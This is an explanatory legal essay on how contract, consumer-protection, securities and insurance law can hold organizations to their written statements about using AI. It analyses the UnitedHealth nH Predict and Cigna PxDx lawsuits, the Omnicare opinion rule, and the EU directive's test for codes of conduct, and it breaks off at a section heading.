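# Holding organizations to their own written commitments about how they use AI

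## What a written commitment is and how practice departs from it

Organizations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or support decisions usually describe those decisions in writing. For example, a health insurer tells its members who reviews their claims, and a bank tells a rejected applicant why it refused the loan. A written commitment is an organization's statement, in a contract, policy, notice, filing or public framework, of how it acts or will act. Deployed practice is what the organization and its AI system do in actual cases, as shown by records and testimony. Practice can differ from the commitment, and much of the law that applies when it does is older than AI.

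UnitedHealth, a US insurer, sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the federal health program for older people. It told members in its plan documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services" they receive. Members and the estates of deceased members sued. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), they allege that the company used a program, nH Predict, in place of physicians to decide how much care to cover after a serious illness, and that employees had to follow the program's output or risk dismissal. UnitedHealth disputes this and says in the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing on how the case should proceed, that physician medical directors made the decisions.

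The question is whether anyone can sue over a gap like that, or establish it by audit, under law not written with AI in mind. The disputed sentence does not mention AI, and an insurer could break the same promise by using a spreadsheet or an untrained clerk.

### Where the commitments appear

Who can complain about a broken commitment depends heavily on where the organization made it.

| Where the statement appears | Who receives it | Who could complain |
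|---|---|---|
| Signed contract, such as an insurance policy or a software purchase agreement | The other party | The other party, for breach |
| Customer notice, such as a loan refusal or a denial of care | The individual customer | The customer, or the regulator for that sector |
| Public policy, such as AI principles on a website | Anyone who reads it | Consumer protection authorities, and sometimes buyers whom it misled |
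| Investor filing or earnings call | Shareholders and the market | Investors who traded on it, securities regulators |
| Internal procedure | Staff | Regulators with inspection powers, employees who report a breach |

These categories overlap. The UnitedHealth sentence comes from the evidence of coverage, a document that tells members the terms of their Medicare Advantage plan and serves as both a notice and a contract. Frontier safety frameworks, in which AI labs describe how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models, are public policies that investors and business customers also read.

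A company's statements to investors involve people who have no stake in the customer's problem. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue a company's leaders on the company's behalf. Cohen Milstein's *UnitedHealth Group Derivative Public Complaint* (2026), filed in one such suit against leaders of the same insurer, alleges that executives publicly committed the company to earnings growth of 13% to 16% a year and that shareholders lost more than $277 billion in value. The growth figures are not statements about AI. A member who lost her nursing care could not bring this claim as a member, nor could the shareholders bring hers.

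Internal procedures are the hardest for outsiders to use, because outsiders seldom know what is in them. Legislators sometimes require organizations to disclose them. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), a health plan must file with the state regulator its written procedures for reviewing treatment requests, and disclose them to anyone who asks. A patient's lawyer can then read them before deciding whether to sue.

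### How the gap arises

Some commitments are false on the day the organization publishes them. A marketing team describes the review process it would like to have, or a compliance officer copies out a recommended procedure that nobody follows. This could easily happen in insurance. Fenwick's *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*, a law firm's overview, reports that nearly one-third of health insurers in a survey did not regularly test their models for bias, although state regulators' guidance recommends it. An insurer in that third has broken its own commitment only if its documents say it does such testing, and in that case the commitment may have been false from the start.

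A statement that was true when written can also become outdated. The organization may retrain the model, move the score at which it refuses an application, or start using the tool on a different group of patients without updating the text. Performance can also decline when the software stays the same, which makes published accuracy figures especially likely to become outdated. Regulators call this decline model drift. The Mississippi Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2026) defines it as decay over time that comes from changes between the data used to train a model and the data it processes in use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. A company's own description of its system presumably becomes outdated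 at least as quickly.

A commitment to human review can also fail when a person signs every decision but approves whatever the system puts out. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a human approve each case is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and it degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises. This can happen even when the reviewer is diligent. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how a person can keep formal authority while the system's output shifts their attention and confidence, and therefore their judgment.

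Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop" because it reassures people without telling them what the human does. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which combinations of humans and AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks. This is evidence about the quality of decisions, but a promise that physicians decide is about who exercises judgment, and a physician who reviews a case badly has still reviewed it. A high rate of agreement with an AI tool also doesn't show much about whether reviewers are exercising judgment, since those who usually agree with a good tool may be doing their job. Nor is deference inevitable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later gradually returned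 to their earlier practice. The remedies it lists include making reviewers record a view before they see the recommendation and auditing a sample of the cases in which they agreed with it.

Much of the UnitedHealth dispute is about this kind of gap. The members say that nurses and physicians took part in reviews but had to follow the program's output. If so, whether the company's sentence is true depends on what "make decisions" means.

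An organization may also describe a tool that it did not build. A hospital or insurer may repeat the vendor's account of a tool that in fact behaves differently, or that later changes in an update the organization never examines. The Mississippi Insurance Department suggests that insurers investigate vendors beforehand and, "where appropriate and available", obtain contract terms that let them audit the vendor or receive audit reports. A small insurer may lack the bargaining power to get such terms. Customers have only the organization's description to rely on. If the organization promised them something in a contract, it normally remains responsible even if the vendor is at fault, though it may have a claim against the vendor.

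The reason practice departs from a commitment affects which legal claim will work. Breach of contract generally requires no bad intent, so an insurer can be liable even if its text was merely out of date. Most securities fraud claims require scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness about the truth. Plaintiffs bringing those claims can make far more use of a statement that executives knew was false when they made it than of an accuracy figure that became wrong as the model drifted, at least until someone told management about the drift.

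### AI-specific law and general law

AI-specific law consists of statutes and rules that impose duties because a system is AI. General law, which includes contract, consumer protection, securities, negligence and sector-specific rules, applies whatever tool the organization used. As a rough test, a law is general if the duty would be the same had the organization employed clerks with a printed manual instead.

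California's SB 1120, in force since January 1, 2025 according to RACmonitor's *California Establishes Guardrails for AI in Healthcare*, contains an insurance rule that applies whether or not a plan uses AI and another that applies only when software is involved. Under the general rule, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity, so a plan whose clerks denied requests by following a manual would violate it. The other rule covers plans that use AI, an algorithm or other software for these reviews, directly or through a contractor. The tool itself may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds or base its determination solely on data about groups of patients, and the plan's written procedures must cover the tool's use and oversight. The general rule opens with the words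 "No individual, other than", and the newer AI rule prevents a plan from arguing that software is exempt because it is not an individual.

In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 entitles a rejected applicant to the creditor's specific reasons, whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. AI-specific laws are written around the technology. A definition in California's Government Code, reproduced by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, covers automated systems that assist or replace human decisions on matters including credit. The definition is used for an inventory of state agencies' systems and imposes no duty on private lenders. In medicine, negligence law requires a doctor to take reasonable care whether or not the doctor uses a diagnostic program, while California's ban on AI systems that lead patients to believe they are dealing with a licensed professional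 applies only to AI. Statutes on frontier AI are also AI-specific.

The state insurance commissioners' model bulletin on AI is a borderline case. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, adopted it in December 2023, and each state chooses whether to issue it. The NAIC (2026) listed 24 states and the District of Columbia as adopters on May 1, 2026, and Mississippi followed in July. The bulletin is not a model law or a regulation. Maryland's commissioner at the time called it "an interpretive bulletin" (InsuranceNewsNet, *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*).

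Mississippi's version of the NAIC model bulletin draws its authority from existing statutes, including the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act, which binds insurers "regardless of the methods" they use to reach a decision. In that respect it is general law. But the department also expects every insurer to maintain a written program for the responsible use of AI systems, an expectation that would not arise if people did all the work. The best way to classify the bulletin is probably by what a regulator could charge. An insurer with no written program has not met the department's expectation, but to penalize it the department would apparently have to show a breach of one of the underlying statutes. Fenwick also says enforcement rests on existing laws such as the unfair trade practice statutes. This remains largely untested. Mondaq's *The implications and scope of the NAIC model bulletin*, from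 May 2025, found no significant enforcement in the adopting states.

The bulletin has no penalties of its own, but it matters here because it leads insurers to write down their commitments. In an investigation, Mississippi's examiners may ask for the program and for documents showing that the insurer followed it for a particular model. If an insurer has written an ambitious program, examiners can use it as an audit criterion, the stated standard against which an auditor compares practice.

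### Lawsuits, enforcement actions and audits

A private suit in federal court begins when the plaintiff files a complaint that describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks for relief. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, an early request to end the case, which the judge decides by assuming that the alleged facts are true. A plaintiff who survives this motion has shown that the claim is legally possible and plausible, but the court has not yet found that anything happened. In discovery, which comes next, each side can require the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Either side may then seek summary judgment, a ruling without trial because the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. The parties often settle during this process. If they do not, the plaintiff must prove the case at trial by what the U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*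 page calls a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that the claim is more likely than not to be true.

Litigating a written commitment takes years. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs filed in November 2023, and the judge ruled on the motion to dismiss in February 2025. In September 2025 the parties proposed to finish exchanging facts in December 2026 and to file any motions for summary judgment by the end of April 2027. The plaintiffs proposed to be ready for trial in September 2027. These dates may have changed, since the docket kept by Georgetown Law lists several later scheduling orders, the latest from September 2026.

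Anyone suing over an AI system has to allege specific facts before seeing the defendant's files, which is difficult because those files contain the instructions to reviewers. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs relied partly on how often, by their account, appeals reversed the company's denials. Discovery greatly improves the plaintiff's position. In March 2026 the court ordered broad disclosure about the insurer's AI-driven claims processes, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. A successful suit can produce money for the people harmed or an order to stop the conduct.

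Regulators can gather evidence without waiting for discovery. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can demand documents, testimony and written answers before it files a complaint. It may start a case once it has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law (FTC, 2025). To prove deception, it must show that a company's statement, silence or conduct would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It does not need a contract or an injured customer as plaintiff. A company can settle without admitting liability by accepting a consent order, which makes the agreed conduct binding and exposes the company to a civil penalty for each later violation. Banks are outside the FTC's general investigative authority. Sector regulators have other tools. For example, California's health plan regulator checks compliance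 with the medical-necessity rules during periodic on-site surveys and can fine a plan for each failure, even if no patient has complained.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with predefined standards. An audit doesn't require a victim or a suspected violation. The auditor has to show that practice departed from the standards, but doesn't have to establish who was misled, how it harmed them or what anyone intended. The auditor reports the findings but cannot award damages or order a company to change.

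Usually the audited organization starts the audit, or a customer does under a contract that grants audit rights. Sometimes a statute requires one. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, has mandated independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023 (*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, 2026). Without a legal duty, access depends on the organization's consent. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers typically negotiate individual contracts with the outside assessors to whom they give non-public information, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

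The word "audit" also covers looser work. Over half of the documents on AI audits reviewed in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) specify no explicit role for an auditor, and over 66% of the audits are concepts or proposals. A company that announces an audit may therefore have bought something closer to a product test. If the audit is a real one, plaintiffs and regulators may be able to obtain the report later, and the company will find it hard to claim it didn't know about a gap that the auditor reported to management.

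## Deciding which sentences can be enforced

A lawsuit or audit over a written commitment has to start from particular sentences, and most documents mix sentences a court would enforce with sentences it would not. Six members of health plans administered by Cigna, a US insurer, sued the company over a program called PxDx, which they say denied their claims. They relied on three passages from Cigna's documents, which the US District Court for the Eastern District of California treated differently in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The first assigned decisions on medical necessity to "a Medical Director", and the judge let a claim based on it proceed. The judge found the second, a duty to pay for "covered health services", too general to show a breach. The third stated exactly when a certain ultrasound counts as medically necessary, but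 it failed because it came from the guidelines Cigna uses to judge claims, and the members were suing for benefits under the terms of the plan itself.

Anyone can do this kind of sorting before going to court, by asking the same things about each sentence:

1. Does it state a present fact, a promise, an intention or an aspiration?
2. Is it specific enough that a record or a test could show it to be false?
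3. Who is it addressed to?
4. What qualifiers, disclaimers or rights to amend surround it?
5. Which version was in force on the date that matters?

### Fact, promise, intention and aspiration

A frontier safety framework can contain four kinds of sentence within a page, illustrated here with invented examples about medical review. "Physicians review all denials" states a present fact, while "Physicians will review all denials" is a promise. "We plan to have physicians review all denials from next year" reports an intention, and "We strive for careful medical review" expresses an aspiration.

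These sentences differ in what would put the organization in the wrong. The statement of fact is false if clerks are handling some denials today. The organization breaks the promise if it doesn't do what it promised, even if it was sincere at the time. The statement of intention is false only if the organization had no such plan when it wrote the sentence, so a company that planned the change and later dropped it did not lie. The aspiration is compatible with almost any conduct.

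A sentence that uses the word "promise" isn't necessarily enforceable. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law, defines a promise as a show of intent to act or refrain from acting "in a specified way", made so that the other person can fairly understand it as a commitment (a course outline from NYU Law reproduces the text). Verkerke, in *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts*, asks students to apply this definition to a professor who says on the first day, "I promise that you'll enjoy Contracts this semester." Enjoyment isn't something the professor does, and few students would think they had a right to it. But a sentence in the present tense can be a commitment if it appears in a contract. The members' complaint quotes the medical-director passage as a description of how Cigna works, but the judge treated it as a requirement of the plan.

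### Specific enough to be false

Contract law calls this requirement definiteness. Under the Restatement, as Davis quotes it in *Contracts in United States Common Law*, terms are "reasonably certain" if a court can tell from them whether someone has broken the contract and what remedy would fit. A New York opinion in Open Casebook's *Indefiniteness* explains that a court enforcing a vaguer promise would be imposing its own idea of what the parties should have agreed. For example, if an insurer promised "appropriate human oversight", a judge could not tell from those words whether a nurse's glance at the screen would be enough.

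Consumer law interprets a statement as a reasonable consumer would, so it can cover some sentences that are too vague for a contract claim. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) said that it generally does not pursue puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. But it had rejected that defense from a company that called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase, set among other grossly exaggerated claims, would lead buyers to think the antenna was better than others. If reasonable people could read a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false reading, even if the other is harmless.

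Securities law also excludes puffery, which it contrasts with checkable statements. Opinion is a further category, and companies use it often.

### Opinions and the Omnicare rule

Companies often put "we believe" in front of a claim. The leading US authority on how far this protects them is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare provided pharmacy services to nursing home residents. In the registration statement it had to file before selling shares to the public, it said it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. That section makes a company liable if its registration statement contains an untrue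 statement of material fact or omits a fact needed to keep the text from misleading. Investors do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Saying "I think the coffee is hot" does not express the certainty of saying "the coffee is hot." An opinion can still create liability if the speaker does not hold it, or if it contains a false fact, as when a chief executive says she believes her televisions are the best available "because we use a patented technology" and the company uses no such technology.

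An opinion can also mislead by leaving out facts about its basis. A reasonable investor who reads "We believe our conduct is lawful" expects that the company made some meaningful legal inquiry. If it never asked a lawyer, or its lawyers advised the opposite, the sentence may mislead even though the executives believe it. But the company need not disclose every doubt. If one junior attorney objected and six senior colleagues approved, leaving out the objection would not make the opinion misleading. Investors expect more checking behind more specific opinions, so a stated belief that there are "1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests a more careful check than a stated belief that supply will meet demand.

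Suppose an insurer writes, "We believe our claims tool is accurate." Under this rule, a later outside study that finds a high error rate would not be enough for investors, but evidence that nobody had tested the tool, or that the company's own test had gone badly, might be. Investors must identify such facts in their complaint, which the Court called "no small task for an investor". The Court didn't decide whether Omnicare had misled anyone, and sent the case back to the lower courts to apply the new standard.

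The decision interprets section 11, but the Court said that the same principles apply in much of the common law of misrepresentation. The FTC similarly holds that it can act against an opinion that the speaker does not honestly hold, that misrepresents its basis, or that the audience reasonably takes as a statement of fact. Investors who sue over codes of ethics or general safety statements also have to deal with these distinctions.

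### Readers, disclaimers and dates

The FTC judges a claim from the viewpoint of the group it is aimed at. It assumes that doctors read a drug advertisement with medical knowledge, and it would judge an advertisement selling a cure to terminally ill people by how it affects an ordinary member of that group. An accuracy figure for a diagnostic program could therefore be fair in a manual for radiologists but misleading on a hospital's page for patients, who may not realize that a program can find 95% of tumors and still raise many false alarms.

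Disclaimers protect a company better against investors than against consumers. The Supreme Court expects an investor to read each statement in light of the hedges and disclaimers around it. The FTC recognizes that many reasonable consumers don't read an entire advertisement, and warns that fine print may not correct a misleading claim. A line on page 40 saying that "automated tools may assist our reviewers" would presumably protect the company more in an investor filing than in a member handbook.

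A clause such as "we may change this policy at any time" mainly protects the company's freedom to change the policy later. A sentence about present practice is still true or false on the day a customer reads it. A clause that lets the company choose whether to perform does more damage, because it can leave the company with no obligation at all. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Definiteness* (2016) gives the example of a seller who promises "such coal as the promisor may wish to sell" and so has no duty to sell any. A hypothetical insurer's sentence, "A physician will review denials where we consider it appropriate", comes close to creating no duty either.

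The surrounding document may also limit how long someone has to sue. One of the Cigna members lost his claim for benefits because his plan set a three-year limit. The judge let his separate claim over the medical-director passage continue because a federal statute set the time limit for that claim.

Policies also change while keeping their names. In a case about Aetna's refusal to cover transcranial magnetic stimulation, a psychiatric treatment, the US District Court for the District of Connecticut (2018) separately cited the October 2013 and October 2015 versions of one coverage policy. Which version counts depends on the claim. A Section 11 claim concerns the registration statement as it stood when it became effective. A deception case concerns the text that consumers saw, and a contract case usually concerns the terms that applied when the insurer made its decision. Since companies can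 replace a web page without notice, anyone who may need to rely on a page should save a dated copy.

### The European test

Article 6(2)(b) of the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) covers most of these questions in one short provision, and is probably the clearest written test available. European Union member states apply the directive through their national laws. Under the article, a business misleads consumers if it breaks a commitment in a code of conduct and several conditions hold.

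The business must have undertaken to follow the code. The directive defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by law, that defines the behavior of "traders who undertake to be bound" by it. An industry charter on AI would fit easily, but a company's own AI policy is a harder case. A single trader can be the "code owner", meaning whoever writes the code or monitors compliance with it, which suggests that one company's rules can qualify. A court might still want rules that other firms can join. The European Parliament and Council left both definitions unchanged in amendments effective from September 27, 2026. A policy outside those definitions could still come under Article 6(1), which covers deception about "the extent of the trader's commitments".

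The commitment must be firm and "not aspirational", with wording such as "we will" rather than "we strive to". It must also be "capable of being verified", so that someone with access to the records could establish whether the business complied. For example, "We will always act fairly" is firm but very hard to verify.

The business must then indicate, in a commercial practice such as an advertisement or a sales page, that the code binds it. This provision does not cover a company that signs a charter but never mentions it to customers. Falsely claiming to have signed breaks a separate rule, because the European Parliament and Council list that claim among practices that are unfair in all circumstances.

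Finally, the breach must be likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as buying or keeping a product. This requirement serves the same function as materiality in US law. The directive does not cover communications aimed at investors, such as annual reports.

The directive makes proof easier than US law does. Under it, courts or authorities can order a business to stop a practice without proof of loss, intent or negligence. They can also require the business to produce evidence for its factual claims, and treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. A private plaintiff in the United States usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before seeing such evidence. The directive doesn't bind US courts, but its conditions are also useful for a first check of American documents.

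### Six sample sentences

All the sentences in this table are invented.

| Sentence | What it states | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously." | Aspiration | Almost nothing, short of proof that the company did not mean it |
| "We intend to have outside experts test our tool next year." | Intention | Records showing that the company had no such plan when it wrote this |
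| "We believe our screening tool treats applicants fairly." | Opinion | Messages in which the responsible managers say they think it does not |
| "Our program finds 94% of fractures on X-rays." | Present fact | A sound test on comparable X-rays with a clearly lower result |
| "We will tell you within 30 days if software helped us refuse your application." | Promise | A log showing that software scored a refused application, and no notice to the applicant by day 31 |
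| "A licensed physician reviews every denial." | Present fact; in a contract, also a promise | One denial that no licensed physician reviewed |

The sentence about safety is weak by itself, but the surrounding text may give it more meaning. The FTC looks at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", so if the page goes on to describe particular tests, the sentence could become part of a factual claim. The fairness sentence can mislead without being false. Under Omnicare, investors could argue that it implied the company had done some testing when it had done none.

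The fracture figure leaves a lot of room for argument, even though it looks precise. If the program found 94% of fractures in the developer's test but 85% at a hospital last month, the company would say it meant the test. A hospital that relied on the figure would answer that it reasonably expected similar performance in ordinary use. A better sentence would name the test, the kind of patients and the date.

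Because the sentence about physicians contains the word "every", a single counterexample disproves it, though one slip among thousands of cases would rarely justify a lawsuit. "Licensed" is easy to check against a state register, but "reviews" is difficult to check.

### A reviewer who sees the case for seconds

The Cigna members allege that over two months in 2022 the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. Cigna argued that medical directors did make the determinations, because the members' own complaint says that doctors use PxDx to reject claims in batches.

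The judge disagreed. The case falls under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. He assumed in Cigna's favor that he had to defer to the company's reading of the plan unless it conflicted with the plan's plain language, and he found that it did conflict. Under Cigna's reading, an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

That ruling took the allegations as true. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Three of the six members could not pursue this claim because a Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx had not processed their requests, and the members had no evidence to the contrary. The rest of the case was still in preparation in August 2026. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the members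 proposed an October 29 deadline for filing their argument to sue on behalf of a class.

The plan's fairly strong wording helped the members, since it specified what kind of person would make the determination. If it had said only that there is "a human in the loop", a doctor who approves a batch of cases with one click would arguably satisfy it, and a court might find the phrase too indefinite to enforce as a contract term. A deception claim would have better prospects, because a reasonable patient probably takes the phrase to mean that somebody considers the case and can change the result.

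None of these bodies of law sets a minimum review time, and a fixed one would work badly because a reviewer can properly reject a duplicate bill in a few seconds, but not a request for weeks of nursing care. It is more useful to check whether the reviewer opened the file, had the authority to overrule the software, and ever used it.

### True sentences that mislead

Suppose an insurer's physicians spend ten minutes on each file before a denial, but the insurer disciplines those who overrule its software more than twice a month. The statement "A licensed physician reviews every denial" would be true, but a member who read it would expect the physician to be free to disagree with the software. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege similar pressure, backed by the threat of dismissal.

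The FTC would call this a misleading omission because the company has left out information needed to keep a claim, or a reasonable expectation, from misleading people. But an omission is not deceptive merely because the missing information would have helped consumers. The Supreme Court likewise said that the omissions clause of section 11 "is not a general disclosure requirement". An investor has to point to a published statement and show which missing fact makes it misleading, so investors have little basis for a claim under that clause against a company that has said nothing about its reviewers.

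Companies take a greater risk when they stay silent toward consumers. The FTC can rely on expectations that come from the sale itself, such as the expectation that a product is fit for its purpose. In Europe, Article 7 of the directive prohibits leaving out material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. It also covers information that a business hides, words unclearly or provides too late. A European insurer that never mentioned physicians could still face a claim that it should have told customers how it decides.

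## Suing on a contract: insurers that promised decisions by physicians

A claim for breach of contract needs a term that the organization agreed to, so members can't bring one over who reviewed their case if the insurer never mentioned its reviewers. UnitedHealth's evidence of coverage does state who makes decisions, and its members' lawsuit, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, has depended largely on that term since February 2025. No court has found that UnitedHealth breached it.

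### What the members allege

Gene Lokken, of Wisconsin, went into the hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. His estate is the first-named plaintiff in a proposed class action against UnitedHealth Group, a suit that a few people bring on behalf of everyone in the same position. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth admits these facts about Lokken and admits that it did not cover the care he received after it denied him coverage, but it disputes most of the rest.

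The members say that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to decide how long it would pay for post-acute care, such as nursing or rehabilitation after a serious illness. The program compares a patient with similar earlier patients and estimates how much of this care the patient will need. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth applied the estimate regardless of what the treating doctor recommended. The members also allege that appeals reverse over 90% of its claim denials, and that UnitedHealth therefore knew the program was inaccurate. Even if that figure is right, it covers only the denials that people appealed, which were probably among the less justified ones.

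UnitedHealth's account of nH Predict has become more detailed. In February 2025 the judge recorded that the company denied using the program at all. Three weeks later its lawyer, Pappas (2025), wrote to him that physician reviewers make the coverage decisions and that the company uses nH Predict "for other purposes". UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Response to Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) includes the phrase "When Defendants Used nH Predict for the Putative Class" in a heading. The parties now seem to disagree mainly about what the program was for.

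### Why unfinished appeals did not end the case

The Medicare Act requires people to finish an appeals process before they sue over benefits, a requirement called exhaustion. A patient like Lokken appeals to an independent reviewer, asks the same reviewer to reconsider, then goes to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the plaintiffs had completed all four steps.

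The members argued that they were challenging how UnitedHealth made decisions rather than the denials themselves. Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota held that the appeals requirement still applied because their claims arose from denials of coverage, but he agreed to waive it. When deciding on a waiver, courts consider whether the claim is separate from the claim for benefits, whether delay would cause harm that later payment cannot repair, and whether finishing the appeals would be futile. Tunheim held that the claims were not separate but that the members had shown the other two.

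On harm, the judge relied on how insurers handle post-acute care. UnitedHealth decides before or during treatment, so a patient who is denied coverage has to pay or go without care, and some of the plaintiffs allegedly got worse or died. On futility, he relied on the members' allegations that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that came near the end of the process, so that nobody could get the final decision needed to sue.

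The waiver may not last, because the judge had to take both allegations as true at that stage and evidence could later contradict them. The federal appeals court for the region has also not decided whether a plaintiff must satisfy all three conditions. UnitedHealth has kept exhaustion among its defenses.

### Why two claims survived and five did not

The members brought seven claims, all under state law. UnitedHealth's main defense was preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Preemption is unusually broad in Medicare Advantage. Before 2003, federal standards displaced only inconsistent state laws. Since then, they have displaced "any State law or regulation" about these plans, except laws on licensing and solvency.

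Contract law is mostly common law, law made by judges, so the court first had to decide whether the clause covers common law. In an earlier case about boat safety, the Supreme Court had held that a clause referring to "a law or regulation" did not cover common law. Judge Tunheim found the Medicare clause broader because it uses the word "any" and has no exception for common-law claims, and because the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the program, had stated that the clause displaces at least some of those claims. He then considered whether each claim would regulate the same subject as a federal Medicare standard or frustrate the standard's purpose.

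| Claim | What the court would have to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust enrichment | Which medical payments the members should have received | Dismissed |
| Insurance bad faith | Whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable | Dismissed |
| Three claims based on Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes | Whether UnitedHealth used reasonable standards to evaluate each claim | Dismissed |
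| Breach of contract | Whether clinical staff and physicians made the decisions, as the documents state | Survived |
| Breach of the implied covenant | Largely the same question | Survived |

Federal rules already specify what Medicare Advantage plans must cover and how they must make coverage decisions. A state-law judgment on whether UnitedHealth decided reasonably would add a second standard. On the contract claims, however, the judge wrote that the court need only "investigate whether UHC complied with its own written documents." The judge rejected the members' argument that the state statutes merely supplement federal law, because the federal rules on coverage decisions are detailed and the members had not shown that states traditionally govern the subject.

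It is a little strange that a state cannot make a Medicare Advantage insurer evaluate claims by reasonable standards, but its courts can use contract law to enforce the insurer's own statement about who evaluates them. The members' lawyer, Danas (2025), defended this distinction with *American Airlines v. Wolens*, a 1995 Supreme Court decision. Federal law bars states from regulating airline prices and services, and the Court held that this law displaced a state consumer protection claim over changes to a frequent-flyer program. But the Court let passengers sue for breach of the program's terms, because the airline had taken on those obligations itself. This seems a sound basis for the distinction, although *Wolens* interpreted a different statute.

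### The attempt to reopen the ruling

UnitedHealth asked for permission to seek reconsideration. Pappas argued that the sentence about physicians follows a federal regulation, which requires a physician or other appropriate health professional to review a request before the plan denies it as medically unnecessary. To decide whether UnitedHealth kept its promise, he wrote, the court would have to evaluate a matter covered by a regulation that CMS enforces. He added that CMS closely regulates the form and content of the evidence of coverage, and that courts in similar cases had found such contract claims preempted.

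The sentence and the regulation do overlap, but a court can establish who made a decision without ruling on whether the patient needed the care. Only a ruling on need would involve the court in coverage policy. Pappas's point about damages is harder to answer. He wrote that to award members the value of the care they missed, a court would have to decide whether Medicare's criteria entitled them to it.

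Judge Tunheim refused permission but clarified that "the contract claims are limited to breaches of EOC terms," meaning terms in the evidence of coverage. The magistrate judge handling the case's preparation later quoted this clarification in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025). To win on these claims, the members must therefore show that UnitedHealth broke a specific EOC term, not just that its reviews were generally unfair.

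Some terms will be much more useful than others. The same documents oblige UnitedHealth to pay "all reasonable and medically necessary expenses", but a claim based on that phrase would presumably depend on what Medicare covers. The sentence about staff and physicians avoids this problem because it concerns how coverage decisions are made.

### Testing the elements of breach

A plaintiff suing for breach of contract generally has to show that a contract existed, that the plaintiff did what it required, that the defendant broke it, and that this caused a loss.

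The contract is the easiest part to prove. UnitedHealth admits that the members received an evidence of coverage setting out the terms of their plans, but says they enrolled with "an affiliate" of UnitedHealthcare, one of the three companies they are suing. The members may therefore have to show that the document binds the companies they named. NaviHealth, another of the three, might argue that it promised members nothing.

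The members should have little trouble showing that they performed their side of the contract if they kept up any payments they owed, but an insurance contract can impose other conditions. UnitedHealth pleads that the members did not complete the appeals in their contracts, that a contractual time limit may have run out, and that they failed to limit their losses. It has to support these defenses with facts about each member.

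Most of the argument will concern breach, and the wording partly supports each side. The full commitment is that "UnitedHealthcare's Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on members' care "based on the appropriateness of care and service and existence of coverage." In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report*, the members describe their contracts as requiring that only physicians decide medical necessity. But the commitment also includes clinical services staff, so UnitedHealth could argue that a nurse's decision satisfies it. The company's stated defense, that physician medical directors made the adverse decisions, is stronger. If the records confirm this for the named members, those members will have trouble proving a breach.

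The second half of the sentence, which states what the decisions are based on, may help them more. A physician who must follow the program's estimate has arguably based her decision on it, even if she signed the denial herself. UnitedHealth would probably answer that an estimate drawn from comparable patients is evidence about appropriate care. That answer would be persuasive if reviewers often departed from the estimate, but much less so if the company punished them for doing so. The judge has not interpreted this part of the sentence.

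The fourth element, loss, has become a separate fight.

### What the implied covenant adds

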